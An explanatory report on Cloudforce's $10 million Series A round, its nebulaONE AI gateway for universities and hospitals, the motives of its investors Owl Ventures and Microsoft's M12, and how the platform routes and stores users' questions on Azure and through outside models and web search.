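# Cloudforce's $10 million Series A and the evidence on its AI platform for universities and hospitals

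## The company, the funding round and the claims made for it

Cloudforce, a technology company in National Harbor, Maryland, near Washington, D.C., sells universities and hospitals a platform called nebulaONE, which gives an institution's members access to AI models from several developers through one login. In January 2026 the company announced that it had raised $10 million in a Series A round led by Owl Ventures, a venture capital firm that focuses on education. M12, Microsoft's venture fund, also took part.

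Simplify's *Cloudforce*, a company profile on a jobs site, summarises the announcement in an entry dated 9 January. The money will go towards expanding nebulaONE worldwide, building up the healthcare business and selling to more of the public sector. The deal also gives Cloudforce access to Microsoft's enterprise sales organisation and product teams. Husein Sharaf, the founder and chief executive, was vaguer in August 2026, when he said the capital "goes towards delighting customers, and to the team members", which confirms that some of it pays for staff. Before the round became public, Cloudforce (2025) had already mentioned hundreds of new deployments planned for 2026 in a release of 12 November.

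The available accounts of the round are trade coverage and reposts of company statements. They include no valuation, no revenue and no split of the $10 million between Owl and M12. Without a valuation, an outsider cannot tell whether the $10 million bought closer to a tenth of the company, which would value it at $100 million, or a third, which would value it at $30 million.

### What the terms mean

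A Series A is usually a startup's first major sale of shares at a negotiated price. The investment glossary entry *Series A* (Altss, 2026) places it at the stage where a company can show that customers want its product and that it can repeat its growth. The lead investor, here Owl, negotiates the price and main terms, and the other investors join on those terms. A strategic investor is a company that buys a stake partly because the investment helps its own business. M12 fits this description because nebulaONE runs only on Microsoft's cloud, so a campus that uses it becomes a bigger Microsoft customer.

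nebulaONE is an AI gateway: software that sits between users and several AI models and handles login, permissions, limits and billing. The University of New Mexico's *NebulaONE*, a page for the university's own staff and students, explains the attraction in practical terms. People reach the leading models with a single set of credentials and do not pay for a subscription to each. They can also build agents, which on nebulaONE are chatbots set up with their own instructions, documents and choice of model. The business school at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA Anderson) has agents that help students register for classes and give feedback on essays, according to Microsoft.

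Cloudforce installs the gateway in the customer's Azure tenant, the institution's own separately administered account on Microsoft's cloud. The university or hospital therefore runs the software under its own security rules and pays for the computing there.

Much of Cloudforce's sales case depends on the difference between paying for AI by the token and paying by the seat. AI models process text as tokens, and developers usually charge for each one. OpenAI estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 600-word essay is roughly 800 tokens. With token billing, one researcher who feeds in long documents all day can cost a lot, while a thousand people who never log in cost nothing. A per-seat licence has a fixed price for each named user, however little that person types.

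### From cloud consultancy to AI platform

Sharaf grew up in Fairfax, Virginia, and repaired computers part time as a teenager. At 18 he took a job at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, without a college degree. He then spent several years as an independent consultant, with the US Department of Commerce among his clients, according to HOT 99.5's *Husein Sharaf, President/CTO, Cloudforce* (2020), a biography on a radio station's website. He started Cloudforce before he turned 30, but the year is uncertain. Built In's *Cloudforce*, another jobs-site profile, gives 2010, while Microsoft (2025) said the company started 13 years before September 2025, which would be 2012.

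For about a decade the company was a consultancy that worked only with Microsoft's products. It moved clients' systems onto Azure, maintained them, and sold related services, among which Clabaugh (2022), in *Cloudforce triples space at National Harbor*, listed "ransomware rescue". The Washington Business Journal put its 2020 revenue at $4 million, and the coverage of the Series A gives no newer figure. The same newspaper described Sharaf as leaving government contracting to others and pursuing commercial clients such as Host Hotels and Resorts. That was at most partly true, or true only for a time, because Meyer (2022), in *National Harbor's Cloudforce is growing fast*, named NASA and three federal departments among the customers.

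Cloudforce had moved from Northern Virginia to Maryland by the end of 2020. Sharaf told Meyer, who was writing for a state marketing site, that Maryland's universities and skilled workers had drawn him. In the Washington Business Journal's *Cloudforce finishes expansion at National Harbor, bucking tech-centricity of Northern Virginia*, he called Northern Virginia "oversaturated with tech companies" and said he would rather be a bigger fish in a less crowded pond. In 2022 the firm had about 50 staff and had just tripled its office to 15,000 square feet. Sharaf expected the move to the cloud to keep the firm growing for another seven to ten years.

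A consultancy like this is an awkward fit for venture capital because it sells its employees' time, so its costs tend to rise with its sales. Venture investors prefer a product that a company can sell repeatedly at little extra cost. By the time Owl invested, Cloudforce also had a product to sell.

The change took under two years. In a 2024 release about its place on a list of fast-growing firms, Cloudforce still counted itself as an IT services business, and Sharaf welcomed generative AI as one more thing to build for clients. On 7 October that year, Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland opened an AI portal built with Microsoft and Cloudforce. Case Western's *University launches CWRU AI portal* (2024) described a modest, free service that let users choose between two OpenAI models and ask questions about files they uploaded, with a daily limit on use. UCLA Anderson had its own version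 running by December.

Two much larger campuses followed in January 2025. California State University, Fullerton, opened a chatbot called TitanGPT to all students and employees, its provost told colleagues (Dabirian, in *TitanGPT Announcement*). On January 31, the University of Maryland launched TerpAI, which its student newspaper, The Diamondback (2025), described as a university-owned chatbot powered by OpenAI. The underlying software was nebulaONE, according to a May release from Cloudforce (2025) about a student hackathon. Campuses put their own names on the platform, so students may use it without knowing who makes it.

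The formal launch therefore came when the product was already in use on at least four campuses. eCampus News published the announcement, *Cloudforce Launches nebulaONE on Microsoft Azure*, in April 2025. Cloudforce promised dozens of models, usage limits for each person and payment only for the cloud resources consumed. It also said it was "collaborating with" over a quarter of the top 25 US research universities, which means at least seven, though "collaborating" might cover anything from a workshop to a full rollout.

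London Business School became the first British customer that spring. The school had been testing ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, and wanted more control and a wider choice of models. The school went from a pilot of nebulaONE to full deployment in two weeks, according to Cloudforce's *London Business School Becomes First UK Business School to Provide AI* (2025). The speed is plausible for an institution of some 6,000 people that already used Azure, since Cloudforce installs a finished product in the customer's existing account.

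Cloudforce took a little longer to change how it described itself. The hackathon release in May still called it a "nationally acclaimed consultancy". In October, Cloudforce (2025) announced Lee Wang as president and chief revenue officer, and in that release Sharaf described consultants who had turned their expertise inward to build a "first product". Wang had co-founded CourseInfo, an early system for running courses online that later merged into Blackboard, and so had sold software to universities before.

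In November Microsoft named Cloudforce its 2025 Education Partner of the Year. Cloudforce presented this as standing out among more than half a million Microsoft partners, but Microsoft judged a smaller field. Chambers, in *Microsoft names Partner of the Year Awards winners for 2025*, reported 4,600 nominations across all categories. The criteria for the education award include making good use of Microsoft's technology. The award is decent evidence that Microsoft liked how nebulaONE was selling, but rather weak evidence of what the platform does for students.

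Cloudforce continued to grow after the round. Ivey Business School (2026), in Canada, opened nebulaONE to its staff and students in February. In August the state of Maryland announced that Cloudforce plans to double the size of its headquarters and add 250 jobs over five years. The Maryland Department of Commerce's *Governor Moore Announces Cloudforce Chooses Maryland for Major AI Platform Expansion* (2026) put the existing workforce at more than 130, over twice its 2022 size, and listed two conditional loans, of $1.25 million from the state and $125,000 from the county.

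### The claims

Six claims about nebulaONE recur in the publicity around the round. Nearly all of them come from Cloudforce itself or from Microsoft.

The best-known claim is about scale. In a January 2026 summary, Simplify wrote that the platform served over three million users at 90 institutions. Cloudforce had already published the three million figure on 25 November 2025 in *Maryland-Based AI Platform Explodes to 3+ Million Students Globally* (2025), whose title refers only to students but whose text also counts educators and healthcare professionals. By August 2026 the company claimed more than four million users. None of these statements specifies whether a "user" is someone who logs in or anyone who is allowed to.

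The reported number of institutions also seems inconsistent with the reported pace of deployment. Cloudforce reported over 85 institutions on 12 November 2025 and 90 about eight weeks later. According to the January summary, it was also deploying to several new organisations every week, and even three a week would have added 24 over that period. Cloudforce may start work with customers well before adding them to the total, or one of the figures may be imprecise.

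An institution on the list may also have adopted the platform only in part. Cloudforce regularly names the University of Oxford among its customers. Oxford's *Piloting Cloudforce nebulaONE® AI platform* invited staff to apply for a "small pilot" that was to run until the end of the academic year. The pilot built on an existing deployment at Oxford's business school, and the university already supported ChatGPT Edu, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot Chat. At New Mexico the platform was in a limited beta test. Both are real customers, but counting either one's whole population as served would overstate the platform's reach.

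Simplify's profile of Cloudforce lists 100% customer retention in 2025 but cites no source. Even if the figure is right, it is less impressive than it sounds, because Cloudforce opened its first campus deployments in late 2024 and added many of its customers during 2025. If contracts run for a year, as is common, most of those customers had not yet had a chance to leave.

Cloudforce has been most consistent about the third claim, that data stay inside the customer's cloud. In the November 2025 award release, it promised that sensitive information "never leaves institutional control". Two months earlier, its chief operating officer, Jesse Kellner, had told Microsoft that customers run the software in their own cloud, so their queries stay within their own security and compliance rules. Cloudforce goes further in its undated listing on Microsoft's software marketplace, where it promises that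 nebulaONE works "exclusively" within the customer's tenant and never exposes proprietary data to the public internet. Case Western Reserve and New Mexico give their own users similar assurances. Although these assurances don't test the system, they carry some weight because universities have their own legal reasons to be careful about such promises. FERPA, the US law that protects student education records, applies to them directly.

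Cloudforce claimed on 25 November 2025 that nebulaONE supplies AI "at a much lower cost than any other platform in the market", but gave no prices for nebulaONE or its competitors. In August 2026 it said its pricing had cut the cost of adopting AI "by roughly an order of magnitude", or about tenfold, again without giving the starting cost.

The company has also described its pricing in two ways. At the April 2025 launch, it said institutions would pay only for the cloud resources they consumed. By August 2026, it was licensing nebulaONE "on the value it delivers". Both descriptions could be true if a campus pays Microsoft for computing and Cloudforce for the software. A comparison with a rival's per-seat price would then have to include both charges, but the launch announcement mentioned only the charge for computing.

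The claim with the most moral weight is about equal access. Sharaf said, also on 25 November 2025, that students at Maryland's community colleges get the same AI models and tools as graduates of London Business School, and that this creates "extraordinary opportunity and equity". The first part may well be right about the software. But nebulaONE lets each institution choose its models and cap each person's usage, and a college with little money has a strong reason to set a low cap. Two students can therefore have the same platform but be able to use AI in quite different amounts. The second part is a prediction about what students gain from access, which can't be tested by counting accounts.

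The last claim is "HIPAA certification", named after the US law that protects patients' health information. According to Simplify's January 2026 summary, Cloudforce won its first healthcare customers after obtaining this certification "earlier this year". The timing is unclear. If "this year" means 2026, the certification and the customers both came in the first nine days of January, and if it means 2025, the wording probably dates from before the new year. Microsoft had already published an account of a clinical research organisation using nebulaONE in September 2025, and by November Cloudforce was counting academic medical centres among its customers. The summary does not identify the certifying body or what the certification covers.

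## How the round compares with others, and what each investor stands to gain

Ten million dollars is a small Series A by recent American standards, but a fairly large round for an education company. In January 2026, the quarterly US report by PitchBook, a data firm, and the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, put the median Series A of 2025 at $15 million (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). The mid-2026 edition lowered that to about $14 million, presumably because some deals were reported late, and gave a median of $19.4 million for the first half of 2026 (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). The 2025 figure is the fairer comparison because Cloudforce's round was public by 9 January 2026 and the investors had almost certainly agreed the price before the new year.

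AI companies usually raise more than other companies in a Series A. *Series A Fundraising Is Scary Exciting and Confused in 2025* (Walker, 2025) gives medians of $15 million for AI companies and $10.3 million for the others, based on data from Carta, whose software keeps shareholder records for startups. Cloudforce's $10 million is close to the median for companies outside AI, which is a bit odd for a business whose main product is access to AI.

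| Source | Companies | Median Series A | Median valuation before the new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook-NVCA, 2025 | All US | $15.0 million | $49.0 million |
| Walker, September 2025 | AI | $15 million | $57.5 million |
| Walker, September 2025 | Non-AI | $10.3 million | $41.2 million |
| PitchBook-NVCA, first half of 2026 | All US | $19.4 million | $64.0 million |
| Cloudforce, January 2026 | | $10 million (actual) | Not found |

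Part of the explanation may be that investors pay most for companies that train their own models, while Cloudforce gives customers access to models that others train. According to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), a startup building general-purpose models might raise its Series A at a valuation of $300 million in early 2026, compared with $55 million for a startup without AI.

Cloudforce's age probably matters too. Most companies at this stage are young and depend on investors' money, whereas Cloudforce had been selling cloud services for over a decade. A company with paying clients can get by with a smaller round, so the size alone doesn't show that investors were lukewarm. The size also doesn't show that nebulaONE was selling well. Walker, citing Silicon Valley Bank, put the median software company at Series A above $3 million in annual recurring revenue (income from subscriptions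 that customers are expected to renew). Cloudforce's $4 million of revenue in 2020 came from consulting, so it isn't comparable to that figure.

The two datasets cover different companies. PitchBook and the trade association include any US company that sells shares to outside investors, whether venture funds, corporations or wealthy individuals, but leave out money from accelerator programmes. They classify each round by the series name on the shares if they know it, and otherwise infer the stage from things like the company's age and earlier fundraising. Carta has exact figures, but only for companies that use its software. Neither dataset includes firms that tried to raise money and failed.

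### What $10 million buys

Cloudforce has no published valuation, so this example uses a hypothetical stake. If the investors received 20% of Cloudforce, the company would be worth $50 million after the round ($10 million divided by 0.2) and $40 million before it.

Twenty percent is a reasonable guess. Dowd (2026), in *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*, reported that the median share sold at Series A was between 19% and 20%, close to where it has long been. Selling 20% would value Cloudforce at $40 million before the new money, which is also close to Carta's median for non-AI companies. This isn't independent support for the guess, because a round of typical size and share has to produce a typical valuation. Dowd's median valuation for all Series A companies in the last quarter of 2025, including the new money, was $78.7 million. To match it, Cloudforce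 would have had to sell less than 13% for the $10 million.

Prices kept climbing after the round. By April, the median valuation for AI software companies was $90 million, according to *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B* (Walker, 2026). In the second quarter, the top 5% of all Series A companies raised money at valuations above $500 million, according to *Series A liftoff* (Walker, 2026). If investors had been willing to see Cloudforce as a fashionable AI company, it could have sold its shares for more by waiting a few months.

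The second example is about how long the money would last. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an employee costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and office space. With no revenue, $10 million would cover the 130 or so people Cloudforce employed by August 2026 for less than five months. The 250 jobs it plans to add in Maryland would cost another $50 million a year once filled. The Series A can start that expansion, but customers or later investors will have to pay for most of it.

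### A cold market for education companies

Worldwide venture funding for education technology peaked at $20.8 billion in 2021, when schools had moved online during the pandemic, and fell to $2.4 billion in 2024. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, reported these figures from the research firm HolonIQ and put the American share of the 2021 peak at $8.3 billion. Funding rose about 11% in 2025, according to HolonIQ's *EdTech hits $2.6B in investment as the market stabilizes* (2026). HolonIQ's *$1B in EdTech Venture Capital for 1H* (2026) then reports a 26% drop in the first half of 2026, from $1.35 billion to $1 billion.

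Other trackers disagree about the details, most sharply about whether funding rose or fell in 2025. Rest of World reported that Tracxn, an Indian data company, counted $16.7 billion at the 2021 peak and less than $3 billion in 2025. Whiteboard Advisors' *The EdSheet 2025 in Review* (2026) found that venture funding for education companies fell by 28%, while HolonIQ found a rise. Whiteboard, a consultancy that advises education investors, keeps its own database of deals and concedes that buyers and sellers often don't publish the price. In a market this small, one or two large rounds missing from one database can turn a rise into a fall. All three trackers agree that funding has collapsed since 2021, and that drop is too big for a few missing rounds to explain.

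Against this background, $10 million looks better. By HolonIQ's count, about 40% of education deals in 2025 exceeded $5 million. That puts Cloudforce comfortably in the upper part of the range, though the count includes very early rounds, which pull the typical size down. A round of this size would make up 1% of the money that education startups raised worldwide in the first half of 2026. It was still much smaller than the largest rounds, such as the $42 million Series A raised in 2025 by Starbridge, an American company that HolonIQ lists under school operations.

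Whiteboard Advisors attributed the weak funding market partly to fear of the big AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched education products in 2025, and general investors hesitate to back a startup whose product one of these companies might copy. nebulaONE has some protection because a university that wants models from several developers can't get them all from one developer's own product. But Cloudforce sells access to other companies' models, which makes it similar to the businesses investors worry about most.

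### What Owl and M12 want

Owl Ventures is one of a few funds that specialise in education. Whiteboard Advisors groups it with Reach Capital and GSV, which began to grow around 2015 as money moved into the field. The coverage of the Series A doesn't give the size of Owl's fund, so it is hard to tell how much this deal matters to the firm.

Owl's potential gain is simpler. It makes money if its Cloudforce shares rise in value and it can eventually sell them, either to a company that buys Cloudforce or on the stock market. In the earlier example, the first investors own 20% of Cloudforce. The company would probably sell more shares before it was bought, which would shrink that portion. If the later rounds matched the typical ones in Walker's figures, with about 12% to 13% of the company sold at Series B and 9% at Series C, the 20% would become roughly 16%. If Cloudforce then sold for $500 million,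 the original $10 million would have turned into about $80 million.

Sales like that happen. Workday, a business software company, paid $1.1 billion in 2025 for Sana, which makes an AI learning platform for companies. But they are rare enough to worry funds that specialize in education. Many of these funds raised their money between 2020 and 2022, at the top of the market, and Whiteboard Advisors found few large sales since then that would justify raising more. Some have responded by investing outside education. Cloudforce's plans for hospitals would suit such a fund, because they give it a share of a second market while it continues to specialize in education. We can only guess whether Owl saw it that way.

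M12 has different motives. Microsoft founded it in 2016 and supplies all its money. Citing two unnamed sources, Jones (2024) reports in *Microsoft gave its venture fund $275 million this year* that the fund received that amount for the fiscal year that included January 2024. M12 usually spent $150 million to $250 million of its yearly allowance and had 110 active investments. In a more recent but undated Microsoft interview, *Why startups will help accelerate global AI transformation*, M12's head, Michelle Gonzalez, said it backs 18 to 20 young companies a year.

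Until 2023, M12 worked much like an ordinary venture fund, looking mainly for financial returns. Gonzalez then changed the strategy to one "tightly aligned to Microsoft", as she put it in Microsoft's *M12 ventures down a new path* (2023). The fund would concentrate on fields such as AI and cloud infrastructure, invest mostly at Series A and Series B, and help its companies sell alongside Microsoft's own staff. More than half the team now helped companies after the investment. Jones reported that some people inside M12 disliked the change.

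A startup that brings customers to Azure year after year can be worth more to Microsoft than the startup's shares are. Microsoft had revenue of $212 billion in 2023, or about $10 million every 25 minutes. Even if M12, Microsoft's venture fund, had bought the whole round and multiplied its money tenfold, the gain would be negligible next to that revenue. M12 probably bought less than half, because the lead investor usually takes the largest part.

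This is common among corporate investors. PitchBook-NVCA found that corporate venture funds took part in deals worth $196.7 billion in 2025, the most in a decade, though they took part in close to half as many deals as in 2021. The report attributes the concentration on AI companies to both financial and strategic aims.

### Where the university's money goes

Universities pay for nebulaONE's computing through their own Azure accounts, so Microsoft earns money whenever someone uses the platform. It was already earning this money before M12 invested.

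Microsoft may also pay to get a customer started. In a September 2025 case study, it described how a clinical research organisation adopted the platform with help from two Microsoft subsidy schemes. ECIF (end customer investment funds) pays for work such as installation and training by Microsoft's partner companies. Azure Accelerate offers money and expert help that Microsoft's *Systems integrator (SI) partner-nominated scenarios* describes as "designed to reduce financial barriers". The case study doesn't include the amount either scheme contributed.

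Microsoft expects to get this money back. On a page for partners in Singapore, it invites them to apply for ECIF money to train a customer if they can project Azure revenue "at a 10:1 ratio". This presumably means ten dollars of expected cloud spending for each dollar of subsidy, so $20,000 of training would need a forecast of $200,000. The rule covers one kind of subsidy in one country, and the terms for Cloudforce's customer may have differed. But Thoughtworks, another Microsoft partner, tells clients that the amount depends on projected Azure revenue, which suggests that Microsoft generally ties these subsidies to the revenue it expects.

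The same case study credits nebulaONE with more than 40 new university customers for Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. This is the best public evidence of what Cloudforce is worth to Microsoft, but some of those universities might have signed up without Cloudforce, and some could already have been spending millions on the rest of Azure. Microsoft also published no spending figures, and the count doesn't distinguish small pilots from services that cover a whole campus.

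If each of the 40 spent $100,000 a year (an invented figure) on computing for nebulaONE, Microsoft would take in $4 million in revenue every year, and more as use grew. Microsoft would have to cover the cost of running data centres from that revenue.

Use may well grow faster than the number of customers. The venture firm Menlo Ventures estimated that the share of large companies paying for AI rose from 55% to 65% over the past year, while the median company's spending more than doubled, according to Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026). Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, so it has an interest in this finding, and the estimate covers companies, not universities. If campuses follow the same path, Microsoft will automatically earn more from each of them, but Cloudforce will benefit only if its licence fee rises with use.

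### Confidence or a cheap sales channel?

On a generous reading, M12's investment shows informed confidence. Microsoft can see how much computing its customers buy, so it could know whether campuses that adopt nebulaONE keep using it. An outside investor would have to ask those customers or take Cloudforce's word for much of this. M12 also turns down most of the startups it meets, hundreds a year by Gonzalez's account.

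A cynic would say Microsoft has found a cheap way to sell more cloud computing. It pays a few million dollars for a stake in a company whose every sale brings Azure revenue, and it makes money overall even if the shares become worthless.

The cynical reading doesn't explain why Microsoft bought shares, since it was already getting the Azure revenue without them. Cloudforce worked only with Microsoft's products, and its customers could already use Microsoft's subsidy schemes. So the stake must have been meant to bring faster growth, a financial return, or some assurance that Cloudforce would not start selling on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Investing for growth or a return requires M12 to believe that the product will sell, but Microsoft could want that assurance simply because it would mind losing Cloudforce to a competitor.

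The generous reading is also weaker than it looks because no public account describes what M12 checked before it invested, or whether it saw Microsoft's sales data. Even if it did, the data would show that universities were paying for computing, which doesn't establish that their students were learning.

Owl's part in the deal is better evidence than Microsoft's that the shares were worth buying. Owl sells no cloud computing, and as lead investor it had to settle on a price. Its judgement isn't fully independent of Microsoft's, because help from Microsoft's sales staff makes Cloudforce more valuable to every shareholder. But if the company fails, Owl loses its money, while Microsoft keeps the Azure revenue it has already collected. The round is decent evidence that two well-placed investors expected nebulaONE to win more customers, but very weak evidence about whether those customers will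 get what they hope for.

### Dependence on one cloud

Microsoft, Cloudforce's partner, also sells universities its own AI assistant, Copilot. Oxford already supported Copilot Chat when it began its nebulaONE pilot, so the two products can compete for the same users on the same campus. Microsoft earns money whichever one they use, but Cloudforce earns money only from nebulaONE. Microsoft could also give universities less reason to buy nebulaONE by adding similar controls and a wider choice of models to Copilot.

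The relationship could also go wrong in less dramatic ways. If Microsoft raises the price of running models on Azure, nebulaONE becomes more expensive to use, and Cloudforce can do little beyond cutting its own fee or steering users to cheaper models. If Microsoft reduces its subsidies, new customers will pay more of the starting costs themselves. Microsoft could also have its sales staff focus on another partner.

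Relying on Azure also limits Cloudforce's market. Microsoft called nebulaONE a natural fit for the research organisation because the organisation already used Azure and had little data to move. A university that keeps its data on Amazon's cloud would have to set up and secure a second cloud account, and perhaps copy data into it, before anyone could use the platform fully. Cloudforce could rebuild nebulaONE to run elsewhere, but that would cost money and might annoy a shareholder with an interest in Azure.

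Cloudforce benefits in return because its engineers have only one cloud to master and Microsoft's sales staff can introduce it to universities that a company of 130 people would struggle to reach. The arrangement is probably good for a small firm in the short run. But Whiteboard Advisors argued that the education companies best able to withstand AI competition are those with their own trusted route to customers. Cloudforce relies partly on Microsoft to reach its customers.

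The dependence could also affect how Owl gets its money back. Microsoft would be a natural buyer for Cloudforce, since it knows the product and already serves the customers. Amazon and Google have less reason to buy software built for a rival's cloud. With fewer likely bidders, Cloudforce would find it harder to get a high price, unless it grew large enough to go public or attract a buyer outside the cloud business.

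## Technical documents: how nebulaONE handles a question and where the data go

Cloudforce's promise that data stay inside the customer's own cloud is easier to check than its claims about scale or cost, because Microsoft publishes its data terms and several campuses publish guides for their users. The strongest version of the promise is on a page from the reseller Carahsoft, *Secure AI Built for Public Sector and Enterprise*, which says "your data never leaves your control". That does not hold for some questions, depending on which model answers and whether the agent searches the web. Cloudforce's *nebulaONE Microsoft Six Pillars of Responsible AI* (2025) says only that customers can "control what data leaves their private Azure environments", which implies that some data do leave and is close to the truth.

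### One question, step by step

Suppose a University of Maryland student wants to know when final exams start. She opens TerpAI, the university's version of nebulaONE, and logs in with her university account, as described in an early support article, University of Maryland's *TerpAI*. Case Western Reserve University's *Guide to CWRU AI* describes a Microsoft login page followed, if prompted, by a check in Duo, an app that confirms the person's identity on a second device. With logins of this kind, the password normally goes to the university's login service, and the gateway receives only confirmation of the person's identity. Neither university documents how the password is handled, so this is an inference from how Microsoft logins usually work.

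She then chooses from the agents her account's permissions allow her to see, and she must accept a set of guidelines before typing. At this point the gateway has only her identity and her choice of agent.

The answer she gets depends on which agent she chooses. TerpAI's default chatbot has no Maryland documents attached, so it can answer only from what the model learned in training. In the support article's example, a vague question about holidays produced a list of American public holidays. An administrator can attach the university's calendar to a different agent, and the same article shows such an agent giving the right dates for the 2024 autumn exams, 11 to 17 December.

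The method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the attached files for passages that match the question and adds them to the text it sends to the model. The files themselves stay in the university's storage. If the student uploads a file of her own, it becomes part of her conversation and other users can't open it.

The gateway then sends the model a block of text that probably contains the agent's instructions, the retrieved passages, some of the earlier conversation and the new question. This is also an inference, since no campus publishes the exact contents. If the agent uses an OpenAI model, Microsoft checks the text for harmful content, runs the model and returns the answer. The model does not store a copy.

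At this step, the model runs on computers that Microsoft operates, in "Microsoft's Azure environment". The university's Azure account holds what Microsoft calls a deployment, which is roughly a private connection to the model with its own settings and bill. Cloudforce says it deploys models within each customer's "isolated, private Azure environment". That slightly overstates the isolation, because Microsoft has to process the question in readable form to answer it.

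Next the gateway adds the exchange to the student's total for the day. She can use about 750,000 words, or roughly a million tokens, according to the University of Maryland's *TerpAI* service page. An alert appears as she nears the limit, and the count resets at 7 p.m. The limit seems to apply to each agent separately, because a student who reaches it can switch to another agent. Keeping this count requires only her identity and the amount used, not the text she wrote.

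Continuing an old conversation also uses up some of the allowance, because the model doesn't retain earlier messages and the gateway has to send them again. If she returns to a 6,000-word chat with a 20-word question, the model may have to process all 6,000 words first.

Finally, the platform saves the conversation. The University of Texas at Austin runs nebulaONE under the name UT Spark, and its privacy guide, *UT Spark*, gives the fullest account of this step. Prompts go into an Azure database, separated by user, that only the university's database administrators can open. When a user deletes a chat, the platform redacts it but does not fully erase it, and it stores any files separately. UT Austin also logs interactions for security and support.

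It is less clear whether Cloudforce's staff can read these conversations. On a development version of its AI website, the University of Maryland says its own team manages TerpAI day to day "alongside Cloudforce engineering". Cloudforce's *nebulaONE.ai Support* lists plans that include regular updates to the platform and the infrastructure beneath it. Engineers can update software without permission to open the database, so their access depends on the permissions each campus grants, which the campus guides don't list. A university can check those permissions itself because the software runs in its own account, which it couldn't do if a vendor hosted the service elsewhere.

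### Where the model runs

The location of the processing depends on the model and on a setting that the university chooses when it creates the deployment.

| What answers the question | Who operates it | Where processing can happen | What the operator may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model on Azure | Microsoft | The chosen geography, a wider data zone, or worldwide | Prompts and answers flagged for human review |
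| Claude, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | The US or worldwide, on Azure | Retained content, including anything flagged, stored on Azure |
| Claude, hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic | Worldwide, on Anthropic's infrastructure | Depends on the agreement; at least 30 days by default for the most capable models |
| Another developer's model, run as a service | Microsoft | The chosen geography | The model stores no prompts |
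| Open model on rented virtual machines | The university | The university's own machines on Azure | Whatever the university saves |

With an ordinary regional deployment, Microsoft processes prompts within the geography the customer chose, though it may move them between data centres there. A "data zone" deployment widens the area to the whole United States or European Union, and a "global" deployment allows processing anywhere Microsoft runs the model. Saved data stay in the customer's chosen geography under all three options. The deployment type isn't given in any of the campus guides, so a Maryland student can't tell whether her prompt was processed in Virginia or on another continent.

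Microsoft also monitors use for abuse. Its software looks for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking the rules and may select a sample of prompts and answers for review. Other AI models do most of the reviewing and store nothing. If a case needs further review, Microsoft keeps the flagged text in a separate store within its own service, outside the university's control, and authorised Microsoft employees can read it.

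A customer can apply to have the storage and human review turned off. Once Microsoft approves, a property called "ContentLogging" appears in the account with the value "false", so a university can verify the change in a few minutes. Without this change, it is hard to know how long flagged text remains, because Microsoft's current page gives no period. Microsoft used to say that it stored all prompts for up to 30 days, but a forum user called Simon (2025) noticed in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that the sentence had disappeared.

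Microsoft's terms are much the same for models from some other developers. According to its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, Microsoft handles prompts to the models it runs as a pay-per-token service and doesn't share them with the models' developers. A university can also run an open model on virtual machines that it rents on Azure and manages itself. This arrangement is the closest to what a buyer would take "exclusively within your tenant" to mean, but most students don't get it because the best-known models can't be run that way.

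Claude is different because its developer, Anthropic, operates it even when a customer buys it through Azure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two kinds of hosting on Foundry, Microsoft's service for renting AI models. In one, Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft's machines, and any text it retains stays there. In the other, the question goes to Anthropic's own infrastructure. Only seven of the 18 Claude models on the current list can run on Azure.

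Case Western Reserve and UT Austin have both offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not among the seven. They presumably buy Claude through Foundry, since the platform is built on Azure. If so, questions sent to that model left Microsoft's cloud. The University of New Mexico tells users that the platform and their data "stay inside UNM's MS Azure tenant," but it also lists Claude among its models. The assurance is fair for saved conversations but hard to reconcile with how Claude handles questions.

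Anthropic sets stricter conditions for its most capable Claude models, Fable and Mythos. It keeps prompts to them for at least 30 days by default, on every platform, to detect misuse that shows only across many requests, according to its *Covered Models*. A customer that enables one of these models in an Azure subscription normally loses the option of having Anthropic retain no data from that subscription. Anthropic is offering temporary exceptions to eligible customers, and since autumn 2026 it has been introducing a way to keep the monitoring data in a cloud the customer controls. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 while its lawyers studied the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relayed a Reuters report.

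InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Claude had no European data zone and that a Dutch bank had barred Anthropic's models on Foundry for this reason. Anthropic's list of deployment types still has only global and US options. Oxford cautions its pilot users that models such as Anthropic's may not yet have full enterprise agreements, and asks them to check before entering highly sensitive data. UT Austin considers "controlled" data generally safe on UT Spark's OpenAI models but doesn't extend that to Claude.

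### Web searches

Web search is the clearest exception to Cloudforce's promise. Maryland tells TerpAI users that data can leave its Azure tenant for another company's whenever a query searches the internet. UT Austin tells its users that an agent may send all or part of their prompt to the search engines Bing or Brave. On the same page, the university says user data are located entirely within its Azure environment, which can't be right for those searches.

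Microsoft's data protection addendum, the contract that sets out its duties towards business customers, does not cover Bing. Under Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, the company's general privacy statement applies instead, and customers who connect Foundry models to Bing accept that their data will flow outside their compliance and geographic boundary. UT Austin describes the searches as private and says neither search engine stores them. That may be true, but the university would have to rely on a weaker contract than the one that protects the rest of the conversation.

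UT Austin's *AI Services* lists three models on UT Spark, and the official agents for all three have web search. To keep a question off the internet, a student has to build a personal agent and turn off its web search.

A question can leave the tenant without exposing anything confidential, as when Bing receives a request for this week's football results. The risk comes from prompts that mix a harmless search with something confidential, such as a draft paper or a classmate's name, because the user may not notice which part the software sends out.

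Other connections may be less visible. At the clinical research organisation in Microsoft's case study, existing rules blocked outbound network traffic. A Cloudforce engineer quoted in the study described writing exceptions "where it needed to happen" and changing the company's code to fit. The engineer didn't identify the traffic, which could have been harmless, such as a connection to another Azure service. To test the promise, a university could ask Cloudforce for a complete list of such exceptions.

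### What Maryland's ratings measure

The University of Maryland rates its AI services by the most sensitive data that people may put into them. Its *UMD Data Classification Standard* sorts data into four levels by the harm that exposure, loss or alteration would probably do to people or the university.

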